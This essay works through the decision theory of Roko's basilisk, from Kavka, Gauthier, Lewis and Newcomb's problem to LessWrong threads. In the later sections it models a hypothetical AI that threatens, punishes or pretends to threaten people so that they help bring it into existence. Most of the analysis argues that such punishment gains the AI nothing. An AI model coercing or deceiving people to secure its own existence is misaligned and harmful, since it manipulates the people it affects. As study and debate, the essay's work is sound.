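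In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson dropped the assumption that the rivals know exactly what the store's owner wants. If the rivals think there is a small chance that she enjoys price wars for their own sake, she has a reason to fight even if she doesn't enjoy them. If she accepts competition in the nineteenth town, she reveals that she doesn't, and she earns 2 there and 2 in the twentieth, for a total of 4. If she fights, she earns nothing in the nineteenth town, but if the last business then thinks it more likely than not that she enjoys price wars, it stays out and she earns 5 in the twentieth.

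The earlier rivals foresee that an ordinary owner would pretend in this way, so they stay out even though they think she is almost certainly ordinary. With Selten's payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance that she enjoys fighting is enough to keep out the first 11 of the 20 rivals. The effect weakens as fewer towns remain, and in the last town an ordinary owner never fights.

Reputation can therefore give someone a reason to punish a past act if other people still have decisions to make, will hear about the punishment, and are unsure what the punisher is like. An AI that wanted only help in 2030 would be like the store in the last town. It also couldn't have built a reputation for punishing before 2030, because it didn't exist then.

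### Kavka's paradoxes

A country that has lost most of its people in a nuclear war may have no later attacks to deter. Kavka imagines a country, N, whose only reliable protection against a rival superpower is the threat of nuclear retaliation. N can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the rival did attack, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race, so N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

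Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people if the offence occurs;
- the intention would very probably deter the offender;
- the threatened harm is very large, but no larger than the offence or only roughly as large;
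- if the offence occurred anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka expects few real cases, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. But he argues that in such a case it would be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He assumes that when enough lives are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, and here that means forming the intention. This conflicts with the common belief that it is always wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He explains that we normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because it has few other effects. A deterrent intention has important effects on what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

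A rational and morally good agent can't, by willpower alone, intend to do what she knows she will have conclusive reasons not to do. She would have to become a different sort of person, perhaps through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that a good person could have a duty to try to corrupt herself. Her future self would then serve the same purpose as the vengeful deputy or the automatic machine.

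Kavka's paradoxes are about morality, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a similar problem that doesn't involve morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will detect what you intend, and if you pass, you will have the money by morning and can keep it without drinking. Kavka thought that a rational person who understood the offer could not form the intention, because she would know at midnight that by the afternoon she would either have the money or not, and so would have no reason to drink.

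### Gauthier and Lewis in 1984

Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink. He argued for this kind of conclusion in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) by reasoning from the intention to the act. Suppose Ann thinks a sincere threat has a 90 per cent chance of keeping Ben at work. A sincere threat then gives her an expected 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, compared with 3 if she makes none, so it is rational for her to make it. But nobody can rationally intend to do something she believes would be irrational. Gauthier concluded that letting the lane go must be rational too, even if the threat fails to deter Ben.

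According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier's view in its general form is that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. On the usual view, Ann should compare 0 with 3 when the time comes and maintain the lane.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, notes an obvious weakness in Gauthier's argument. Gauthier seems to infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that we would benefit if it were. Ann would certainly benefit if Ben believed she could rationally ruin the lane, but that doesn't show that ruining it would be rational.

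David Lewis replied to Gauthier the same year in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He accepts that it can be right to form the intention but denies that it is then right to carry it out. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answers that the two judgements are about different things, since Ann forms her intention on one day and ruins the lane on another. He adds that, sadly, an act someone should perform might cause one they should not.

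Lewis also mentions a better argument for Gauthier's side. An intention has to include some motive for acting on it, so to acquire the intention Ann would have to acquire a desire to let the lane go. Letting the lane go would then be rational because it would satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire did not fit with her other desires. Similarly, if an AI's makers gave it a goal of punishing bystanders, punishment would serve that goal, but the AI would still have no reason to punish for the sake of its other goals.

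Lewis doubted that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After an attack, no commander would know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war, so none could know when deciding that retaliation would be useless. Lewis thought that the intention to strike back only if it would do some good was frightening enough to deter anyone. This reasoning doesn't apply to the basilisk, because the AI is supposed to know that 2030 is over and who helped.

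According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Mark Vorobej used Gauthier's own test to argue against him. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after an attack it is to refrain. So if acts are rational when they express the best disposition, retaliation is irrational once deterrence has failed, and someone who foresees this can't rationally intend it. Gauthier could answer that it is best to be the kind of agent who stands by old dispositions, but that, too, is best only before the attack. Brams and Kilgour, who studied deterrence with game theory, thought Gauthier's calculation was sensible only if a precommitment guaranteed the retaliation, as Ann's contract does.

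MacIntosh defends retaliation differently. He thinks a rational agent in Kavka's situation should change its preferences, because its present ones would be better served if it had others. Both the intention to retaliate and the retaliation itself would then be rational in the ordinary sense. The difficulty then becomes whether an agent can change its preferences in time to deter anyone.

By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his view and now distinguished threats from assurances. Suppose a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring a neighbour that he will help with hers later. Keeping his word leaves him worse off than breaking it would, but still better off than if he had never given it. If Ann's threat fails and she carries it out, she gets 0, whereas she would have had 3 if she had never made it. The failure shows her that the plan did not serve her aims, so Gauthier concluded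 that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational.

Gauthier made an exception for policies. Suppose Ann meets ten such situations and threatens every time, and nine of the threats work. She gets 8 from each success and 0 from carrying out the tenth threat, for a total of 72, compared with 30 if she never threatens. She can therefore rationally carry out the tenth threat as part of the policy. But if carrying it out left her with −100 instead of 0, her total would be −28, and the policy could not justify it. Gauthier called a threat of this size apocalyptic and thought that no rational agent could sincerely make one. He also suspected that threats might be pointless between fully rational people, since the rational response could be a policy of resisting them.

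None of these arguments gives the AI of 2060 a reason to punish people for what they did in 2030. Even on Gauthier's original view, Ann's threat is worth making because it affects what Ben does next. An AI created after 2030 can't have formed an intention in time to affect whether anyone helped in 2030. Anyone defending the punishment would have to claim that a disposition can be worth having for a benefit it does not cause. Philosophers have debated such benefits mainly in connection with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

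### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) describes a version with two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A being has already predicted your choice, and as far as you know, it has never been wrong about your choices. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

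| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

You get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains. But nearly everyone who takes both finds the opaque box empty, while nearly everyone who takes only that box gets $1 million. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's observation that almost everybody finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. It also cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

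The two main answers correspond to two ways of calculating the expected value of an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world given that one performs the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S ranges over the possible states, P(S | A) is the probability of S supposing one does A, and u(A, S) is the value of the result. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

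- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers developed in the 1970s largely in response to Newcomb's problem, uses the probabilities of states that the act can't influence:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

K ranges over everything relevant that the agent cannot causally affect, which here is whether the million is in the box. Let *m* be the probability that it is.

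- One box: *m* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *m* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *m*. The predictor's record may affect your estimate of *m*, but not this difference.

### Why the fixed contents do not settle the dispute

A defender of EDT can accept that the money is already in the box or not, and that her choice doesn't put it there. She thinks her choice is very strong evidence about what the box contains, and that this is a good enough reason to take only that box.

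The argument for taking both boxes has the same form as the argument against calling the doctor, which fails if the doctor can raise the patient's chance of recovery. Causal and evidential decision theory agree about calling the doctor, because the call both causes the patient's recovery and is evidence of it. They disagree about the boxes because the choice is evidence about their contents but does not cause them.

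*Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper proposing a rival to both theories, states the principle that favours taking both boxes. If we prefer A to B both when X is true and when X is false, and our choice cannot causally affect X, then we should prefer A to B. The fixed contents of the boxes show that the causal condition is met, but not that it is the right condition. A defender of EDT would also require that our choice not be evidence about X, and in Newcomb's problem it is.

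People who argue for taking both boxes sometimes imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that you take both. EDT allows for this, because the friend knows something that you do not. If you could see the million yourself, its probability would be 1 whatever you did, and EDT would also favour taking both, by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. So under EDT, the case for taking one box depends on your not knowing what is in the opaque box.

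The usual argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so get rich. With a 99 per cent predictor, they average $990,000, while people who take both boxes average $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply, as the same paper reports, that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Someone who takes both boxes and gets $1,000 would have got nothing if she had taken only the opaque one, so her choice did not cost her the million.

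Medical examples also count against EDT. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a liking for coffee, and coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of heart disease, so EDT seems to imply that people should avoid it, although avoiding it would protect nobody. Defenders of EDT often reply that someone who likes coffee can already tell that she does, so drinking it gives her no further evidence. This reply may work for coffee, but it is less clear that people in Newcomb's problem can know themselves well enough for their choice to give them no further evidence.

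Causal decision theory would also favour taking one box if the choice could bring about the earlier prediction, as Dummett's chief hoped his dancing would bring about earlier bravery. The dispute is about what to do when the choice has no such influence.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem are common, in answer to people who dismiss it because nobody will ever meet a predictor like the one it describes. He imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000 or decline it, and each gets a million dollars if the other declines. If both take the thousand, they get $1,000 each, and if both decline, they get a million each. If only one takes it, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

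The prisoner's dilemma is also very close to Newcomb's problem. In both, I can take an extra thousand if I want it, and nothing I do affects whether I get the million. I get the million in Newcomb's problem if a predictor expects me to decline the thousand, and in the prisoner's dilemma if you, the other prisoner, decline yours. Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter if you are enough like me, because one good way to predict my choice is to put a replica of me in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-by-atom copy, a computer simulation, or another person.

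Lewis also thinks the prediction can come before, during or after my choice, as long as I can't influence it. The replica doesn't have to be a good one either. If *a* is the probability that we choose alike, whichever choice I make, the expected payoff under EDT is *a* × $1,000,000 for declining and (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking the thousand. EDT therefore favours declining if *a* is above 0.5005, which is hardly better than chance. Below that level, EDT and CDT both favour taking the thousand.

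The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if a player's opponent makes the same move with probability *a*, her expected payoff is 10*a* from cooperating and 15(1 − *a*) + *a* from defecting. Under EDT, cooperating is better if *a* is above 0.625. If the players are deciding whether to help build a coercive AI, a player who expects others to reason as she does can treat her own refusal as some evidence that they will refuse too. Under CDT, that evidence should not affect her choice, though she may still care about it for other reasons.

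Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two people were, even if he were certain they would choose alike, because the other person will decline or not regardless of what he does. Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines having an exact double in another half of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double does too, so he can get a bird killed over there by throwing a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing", which is not real causation but, he thinks, is just as good for getting things done.

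Other philosophers, including Woodward (2006) in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, question whether the two problems are the same. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, accepts the comparison and uses it to explain why both answers are appealing. In his view, people should take one box if the problem will be repeated an indefinite number of times, and both if it happens only once. That fits the results about reputation, since a player's choice in a repeated game can affect how others treat her later, and CDT takes such effects into account.

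### What this means for a late punisher

The basilisk can be written as a Newcomb problem in which the AI chooses and the people of 2030 predict its choice. Their help corresponds to the $1,000,000, and what the AI saves by sparing bystanders corresponds to the $1,000. In the example from the first section, if people expected punishment, the AI got 140 by punishing and 200 by sparing. If they did not, it got −40 by punishing and 50 by sparing.

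Under CDT, the AI should spare the bystanders, because it cannot control what people expect, and sparing them is better whatever people expect. This changes only if punishment can still influence something. Suppose punishing the 60 bystanders would lose the AI 60 units of value but lead 20 more people to help with a later project, each worth 5 units to the AI. The AI would gain 100 units and be 40 better off, but it would be punishing for the sake of the later project.

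CDT can also favour a precommitment made early enough. Ann's contract is a good idea under CDT because it causes Ben to go on helping. The AI's builders could do something similar in 2030 if they could bind the AI reliably and let people know. This would give the builders a reason to act in 2030, but it would not give an AI that was free to choose in 2060 any reason to punish.

EDT can give a different answer if the AI has not yet learned what happened in 2030. Let *c* be the probability that people correctly expected what the AI would do, whether it punishes or spares. The expected value is then 140*c* − 40(1 − *c*) for punishing and 50*c* + 200(1 − *c*) for sparing, so punishing is better if *c* is above about 0.73. If *c* is 0.9, for example, punishing is worth 122 and sparing 65.

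Once the AI learns that 40 people helped because they expected punishment, EDT favours sparing the rest, by 200 to 140, just as it favours taking both boxes when you can see the million. The AI has to know who the bystanders were to punish them, so ordinary EDT will rarely give it a reason to do so. Someone who thinks it should punish anyway has to hold that it should follow the plan that looked best before it learned who had helped, which is the idea behind updateless reasoning.

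Such a plan would also depend on how well people in 2030 could predict the AI. Kavka's country had to form a real intention because its rival would probably see through a bluff. If people in 2030 could not tell an AI that would punish them from one that would not, the AI would gain nothing by being the kind that punishes. For example, if their guesses were no better than a coin toss (*c* = 0.5), the AI could expect 125 from sparing the bystanders and 50 from punishing them, even before it knew anything about the past.

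## Roko's argument and the replies to it since 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, proposed that a superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition. In a post of 23 July 2010, Roko argued that an AI with this goal, though benevolent, might punish people, and concluded that nobody should build one.

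Such an AI could prevent a great deal of death and suffering, so by its own standards it should exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have precommitted to punish people who had known about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this punishment would give more. He thought the AI would be especially likely to punish those who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of working out what it would do. Roko was warning against such an AI, though some later accounts described him as recommending it.

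Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on LessWrong for about five years. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake", according to the wiki article *Roko's basilisk*.

The same article quotes Yudkowsky's answer to Roko's own version of the scenario. He said the probability was about zero that a Friendly AI, his term for one that reliably promotes good ends, would punish people in this way. If he had expected a design to do this, he said, he would have built a different AI. People object to threats and cruelty, so an AI that pursued what people value would have a reason to avoid both. But this reason doesn't apply to later versions of the basilisk, in which the AI has some other goal and values its own existence as a means to that goal.

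### Timeless and updateless reasoning

Roko needed a decision theory under which an AI could act to influence what people did before it existed. He used Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which treats a decision as the result of a calculation that may take place in more than one brain or computer. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might work through the same reasoning as you. Under the theory, you should compare what would happen if that reasoning favoured taking one box, both in your mind and in the predictor, with what would happen if it favoured taking two. If it favours taking one, the predictor will have put the million in that box. By similar reasoning, two players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if both follow the theory and know that they both do.

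*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) objects that Yudkowsky never constructed this theory, despite writing a 120-page paper about it, so nobody can determine what it implies in a given case or whether a consistent version is possible. This is a good reason to doubt claims that the theory would require an AI to punish. It is a weaker objection to the basilisk in general, since an AI could follow a plan made in advance without a complete theory of why it should.

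The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory, which chooses between whole policies, or rules for what to do in each situation that might arise. Suppose someone who predicts you very well tosses a coin. On heads, he gives you $10,000 only if he predicted that you would pay him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. Paying now can only lose you money, so both causal and evidential decision theory favour refusing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay because that policy looked best before you saw the coin.

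An AI that knows who the bystanders were is like someone who has already seen tails.

### Alice and Bob

Roko's reasoning is easiest to follow in a case with only two agents. Alice lives now, and Bob is a computer program that will run years later. Alice has Bob's code and is certain that it will run. Suppose she could leave Bob some money, which would cost her 10 and be worth 50 to Bob. Bob could harm her interests by 100, but doing so would harm its own by 1.

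If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can tell from the code that it will not harm her. By the time Bob runs, she will already have left the money or kept it, and harming her would only waste resources, so she keeps it. But if the code makes Bob harm her unless she has paid, she can tell that too. She would rather lose 10 than 100, so she pays, and Bob gets 50 without spending the 1 it would take to harm her. Bob, the later agent, therefore seems able to blackmail Alice, the earlier one.

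The code already exists when Alice reads it, and reading it causes her to pay, so nothing travels backwards in time. Bob's later reasoning matters only because Alice has, in effect, already run the relevant part of it in her head.

The people of 2030 are in a much weaker position than Alice because they don't have the 2060 AI's code and can't be certain that such an AI will ever run.

### What a policy of punishing is worth

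A small model makes it easier to compare the replies to Roko. Let V be the value the AI places on existing, and k the value it would lose by punishing. Let p1 be its chance of coming to exist if its policy is to punish, and p0 its chance if its policy is not to punish.

Once the AI exists, it has V whatever it does, so punishing is worth −k. Judged in advance, a policy of punishing is worth p1(V − k) and a policy of not punishing is worth p0V. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if

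p1(V − k) > p0V.

Suppose V is 1,000, k is 1 and p0 is 0.50. Not punishing then has an expected value of 500, so p1 must exceed 500 ÷ 999, or about 0.5005, for punishing to be the better policy. Punishing would therefore be justified if it raised the AI's chance of existing by just over 0.05 percentage points.

This threshold is low because, in the example, the AI gives up little by punishing and its chance of existing starts well below 1. If k is 100, p1 must exceed about 0.556. If k is 1 but the AI is already 99.9 per cent likely to exist, p1 would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Roko's version avoids this difficulty because his AI gains by existing sooner, even if it is certain to exist eventually. A participant in *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread from 2014, quoted an estimate that each day's delay would lead to about 150,000 deaths.

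The comparison still holds if the future is fixed. Suppose the AI's probability of existing is 0.60 with a policy of punishing people (p1) and 0.50 without one (p0), and that the AI will in fact exist and punish people. It can still be true that the AI would have been less likely to exist without that policy, even though it will in fact have it.

If the AI's policy cannot affect people's choices, p1 equals p0, so punishing gains the AI nothing and is worth less than not punishing for any k above zero. With the figures above, punishing is worth 499.5 and not punishing is worth 500.

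Much therefore depends on the meaning of the AI's chance of existing "if its policy is to punish". Under causal decision theory, a policy the AI adopts in 2060 makes no difference to events in 2030, so p1 and p0 are equal. Under timeless decision theory, they can differ if people in 2030 carry out the same reasoning as the AI.

Updateless reasoning also raises a puzzle about which point of view the AI should choose from. The formula treats the AI's existence as uncertain, but an AI can't consider anything until it exists, so it never had that point of view. It would have to choose as if it didn't know that it exists, and it isn't clear how much else it should pretend not to know.

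### No causal gain

In 2010, LessWrong users mostly rejected Roko's argument because an AI that already exists would waste resources by punishing people for past decisions. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. He said causal decision theory can express it formally, since the future cannot cause the past.

Yudkowsky also thought this objection to the basilisk might not be enough. Many academics have challenged the claim that rational agents always defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and he thought most of their challenges also count against the objection. For instance, if you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, you should sometimes act for a benefit that your act does not cause.

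This objection is the one that depends most on causal decision theory. Ordinary evidential decision theory also favours sparing the bystanders once the AI knows who helped, so the objection fails only against an AI that follows a plan chosen without that knowledge. (Which decision theory a real AI would use is a separate question.)

Participants in *Todays xkcd* disagreed about whether an AI could adopt such a plan. One argued that the AI could precommit after people had made their decision, as long as it did so before learning what they had decided, as if the decision were in an unopened box. The participant said the AI could still "affect" whether it was in a world where people had given in or one where they had refused, even though they had already decided, just as someone in Newcomb's problem can "affect" the contents of the box.

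A user called bogus doubted that an AI could do this, and another participant objected that nothing can precommit before it exists. A third thought the timing was irrelevant. One participant admitted to not understanding acausal trade and doubted that anyone did. Acausal trade is the usual name for bargains between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem answers the objection that the AI is already in one world or the other, at least for someone who would take one box. But the comparison puts the people of 2030 in the predictor's role, and it holds only if they can predict the AI well.

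The AI would also have to commit itself before it learned what people had done. That would be difficult for an AI that learned about the world from historical records, because it would probably know what they had done before it could commit to anything.

### How much people can know about the AI

Yudkowsky's other objections in 2014 did not rely on causal decision theory. He said that under his own theory, even two agents who are trying to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma must know certain things about each other to succeed. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about a future AI to make themselves vulnerable to its blackmail, even deliberately. In the model, this means that p1 and p0 are equal because people can't tell which policy the AI will have.

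Horosphere, a LessWrong user worried about the basilisk, questioned this in 2026 after asking the forum for a clear reason why acausal extortion does not work. Horosphere thought a rough understanding of the AI might be enough, because most of a superintelligence's mind would have nothing to do with the decision to punish, and the argument for punishing is short enough for a human to follow. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a strong chess program will usually value a queen above a pawn, even though nobody can predict its exact moves.

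A user called interstice replied that people have a good theory of chess and long experience of it, but have neither for how superintelligences would deal with agents they can't communicate with. Interstice added that by the time an AI made such a decision, its ideas might have gone through the equivalent of millions of years of intellectual history.

*Acausal normalcy* gives some support to the view that a rough understanding could be enough. It argues that two agents can reach an agreement without simulating each other, by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes much less computing power. So a human brain's inability to simulate a superintelligence isn't by itself a good reason to dismiss the basilisk.

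A proof about an agent still has to start from facts about that agent. Alice could prove what Bob would do because she had Bob's code. People in 2030 might prove that any AI of a certain kind would punish bystanders, but they would have to guess whether the AI of 2060 will be of that kind.

Another worried LessWrong user tried to avoid the problem by imagining that the blackmailer was an alien of roughly human intelligence who controlled a superintelligence. The alien might be easier to understand than the superintelligence. But people know nothing about what this alien wants, and a respondent asked how it could blackmail anyone who did not know its demands.

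### Pretending to threaten

Even if people could be persuaded to expect punishment, the AI might do better not to punish anyone. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, comparing the AI's choice to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma while the other player cooperates.

Suppose again that V is 1,000, k is 1, p0 is 0.50 and p1 is 0.60. The table gives the value of three policies, judged in advance.

| The AI's policy | If people cannot recognise a pretence | If people always recognise a pretence |
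|---|---|---|
| Threaten and punish | 599.4 | 599.4 |
| Threaten but do not punish | 600 | 500 |
| Do not threaten | 500 | 500 |

"Threaten" here means only that people would expect this kind of AI to punish them, since it can't send them a warning. If people can't tell when an AI is only pretending to be of this kind, pretending is the best policy. If they can tell with probability *d*, pretending is worth 600 − 100*d*, so punishing is better only if *d* is above 0.006.

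That condition is easy to meet. When punishment uses so few of the AI's resources, the AI would have a reason to punish even if people recognised a pretence only 1 time in 100. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds only if people can almost never tell the difference.

A participant in Horosphere's thread argued that someone who has only thought about the basilisk loosely and philosophically, without doing any mathematics, is nowhere near being able to tell an AI that would punish from one that would not, and that the AI would know this. The participant recalled an earlier discussion in which Nate Soares, an AI researcher, answered "Flatly: yes" when someone asked whether the relevant probability could really be below something like 1 in 10²⁴.

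Soares gives no calculation, but *d* might be so low because people could recognise a pretence only if their beliefs varied with what the AI was really going to do. In 2030, their beliefs about the basilisk would come from things like forum posts, conversations and their own reasoning, which would all be the same whether or not the AI of 2060 punished anyone.

Horosphere considered an AI that works through the argument for punishing in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the result. Horosphere thought this might work under evidential decision theory, letting the AI gain people's help without punishing anyone. It would not work under a theory like Yudkowsky's, because the same reasoning determines both what the human expects and what the AI does. If the AI could rationally ignore the conclusion, the human must have been wrong to accept it.

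But people can be wrong about this, and if they are, their fear is not evidence that the AI will punish. Horosphere's rejoinder works for a human whose reasoning matches the AI's exactly, but it is hard to show that anyone's reasoning does.

Pretending that it will punish people is also a good policy for an AI that uses updateless reasoning, as long as they can't tell it is pretending. Such an AI chooses its policy in advance, and it would have no reason to choose actual punishment, which uses more resources, if both policies looked the same to everyone it was trying to influence.

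### Refusing threats and accepting trades

In his first response to Roko, in 2010, Yudkowsky said that an obvious way to deal with acausal bargains was to accept the ones that benefit both sides and ignore all attempts at blackmail. He admitted that proving this formally would take a more developed version of timeless decision theory. In a later statement quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, he said that the decision theories he had helped to develop imply that rational agents ignore blackmail threats.

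The case of Alice and Bob shows how refusal could work. Bob's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Alice pays if threatened | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bob will harm her unless she pays | 50, −10 | −1, −100 |
| Bob makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice never pays when threatened and Bob's policy takes this into account, Bob does better not to threaten her, and she loses nothing. She can still accept a fair trade. Suppose that, in return for the money, Bob will do something that is worth 20 to her and leaves Bob 5 worse off. She gains 10, Bob gains 45, and both do better than if they had never dealt with each other. The difference between this trade and a threat is close to Gauthier's distinction between assurances and threats.

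A participant in *Todays xkcd* asked why an AI with enormous resources would not simply reward its creators. Another expected a mixture of rewards and punishments to work best. Promises of reward have some of the same problems as threats, because once the AI exists it gains nothing by keeping them, and people can't tell whether it would. But people have less reason to resist a promise, so an AI that could make itself predictable would have a good alternative to threats.

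The reasoning in the table also works against Alice. If Bob's policy is to harm her unless she pays, and her own policy can't change his, she loses less by paying. Each of them does best if the other has to treat their policy as fixed. The participant who compared people's decision to an unopened box recognised this. Someone who resolved to refuse before working out what the AI would do could escape the threat, but the participant doubted that humans can bind themselves so firmly. A person who can't or won't follow the argument to its end will never give in, and is just as safe as someone who made that commitment.

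Refusing could be the better policy even if some threateners are stubborn. Suppose a fraction *x* of possible Bobs would threaten Alice and carry out the threat even if they knew she would never pay, and the rest threaten her only if they expect payment. If her policy is to pay, every Bob threatens her and she loses 10. If her policy is to refuse, she expects to lose 100*x*, so refusing is better if *x* is below 0.1. A stubborn Bob loses 1 and gains nothing whenever Alice refuses, so the more people refuse, the less reason there is to be stubborn.

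This reply works only if Alice reasons about policies or has committed in advance to refusing. Under causal decision theory, if she is sure that Bob will harm her unless she pays, she should pay, because paying prevents the harm. This weakens the reply less than it seems, because Bob would never carry out the threat if it also followed causal decision theory. Alice's refusal matters mainly when Bob has abandoned that theory, and she can abandon it too.

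In 2014, bogus also argued that if people refuse, the punishing AI never gets built. Others replied that it would still be built, only later, and that some people might build it even if most refused.

In 2026, someone replied to Horosphere that whether acausal extortion works is a choice rather than an objective fact, because people who act on the threat create the incentive to make it. Horosphere asked whether everyone always has that choice, suggesting that a person who had thought about the AI at length before hearing about refusal might already be a target, and might have to give in if the punishment were severe enough.

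Another participant conceded that extortion doesn't work in general, because few people let themselves be targets, but argued that this would not protect someone neurotically committed to becoming one.

The concession may go too far. Worrying about the argument, or having thought about it for a long time, doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to punish someone. The AI has a reason only if its policy affects what the person does. Someone anxious about the basilisk is responding to an idea, and would probably respond in the same way if the AI's real policy were the opposite. The AI also gains nothing from threatening someone who thinks about the threat and still does nothing to help.

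### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

In Horosphere's thread, interstice pointed out that the people of 2030 might have to worry about two possible AIs with opposing values, rather than one, and that the second might punish anyone who had helped to create the first. Someone who helped create the first AI to avoid being punished by it would then risk punishment by the second.

Philosophers make a similar objection to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because they would lose only a finite amount and might gain an infinite reward. But other gods are possible too, and some might punish people for following his advice. LessWrong users also compared the basilisk to Pascal's mugging, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story in which a stranger promises Pascal a vast amount of extra happy life in return for his money.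 One user remarked that Pascal should also consider that the stranger might have magic powers and use them to hurt him if he pays.

The first section's example can be extended to include a rival. A person loses 10 by helping and 100 if she is punished. Let *a* be the chance that an AI punishes her for not helping, and *b* the chance that a rival punishes her for helping. She expects to lose 100*a* if she doesn't help and 10 + 100*b* if she does, so helping is better only if *a* − *b* is above 0.1. If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.01, she expects to lose 2 by not helping and 11 by helping.

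Horosphere replied that the possibilities are not equally likely. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to want to exist, so an AI that punishes people for not helping is more likely than one that punishes them for helping. The original basilisk is also the most famous version, so it might be a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate settle on because it stands out.

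According to interstice, what stands out to humans has very little effect on which AI they build. Making one AI more likely also makes another less likely, so the second would have as much reason to influence people as the first. Horosphere suggested that AIs indifferent to human beings might cooperate with one another instead of competing. But interstice replied that such AIs would probably differ from each other as much as they differ from AIs that value people, and so would have no special reason to form an alliance. AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest single group, since attempts to give an AI human values could fail in so many different ways.

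Neither of them could show how these probabilities compare. Horosphere is right that they need not cancel exactly, but the person in the example is still better off not helping if the difference is smaller than the loss from helping divided by the loss from punishment.

That condition becomes harder to meet as the imagined punishment gets worse. Horosphere thought that responding to the basilisk changed the chance of a significant outcome by more than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps by more than 1 in 100. Another participant's best guess for the probability at stake was about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred, because many unlikely things would have to happen. For example, the AI would need to have enough information to recreate the person and no better use for its resources. If helping the AI does a person 10 units of harm, a difference of 1 in 100 justifies helping when the punishment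 is worse than 1,000 units, but a difference of 1 in 10 billion does so only when it is worse than 100 billion.

Horosphere argued that avoiding sufficiently extreme suffering matters more than anything else. Anyone can imagine a punishment that bad, and a critic replied that a possible outcome has to be likely enough as well as bad enough. If the loss were unlimited, any difference in probability, however small and in either direction, would justify any sacrifice. A person who accepted this would have to change course whenever she thought of another possible AI.

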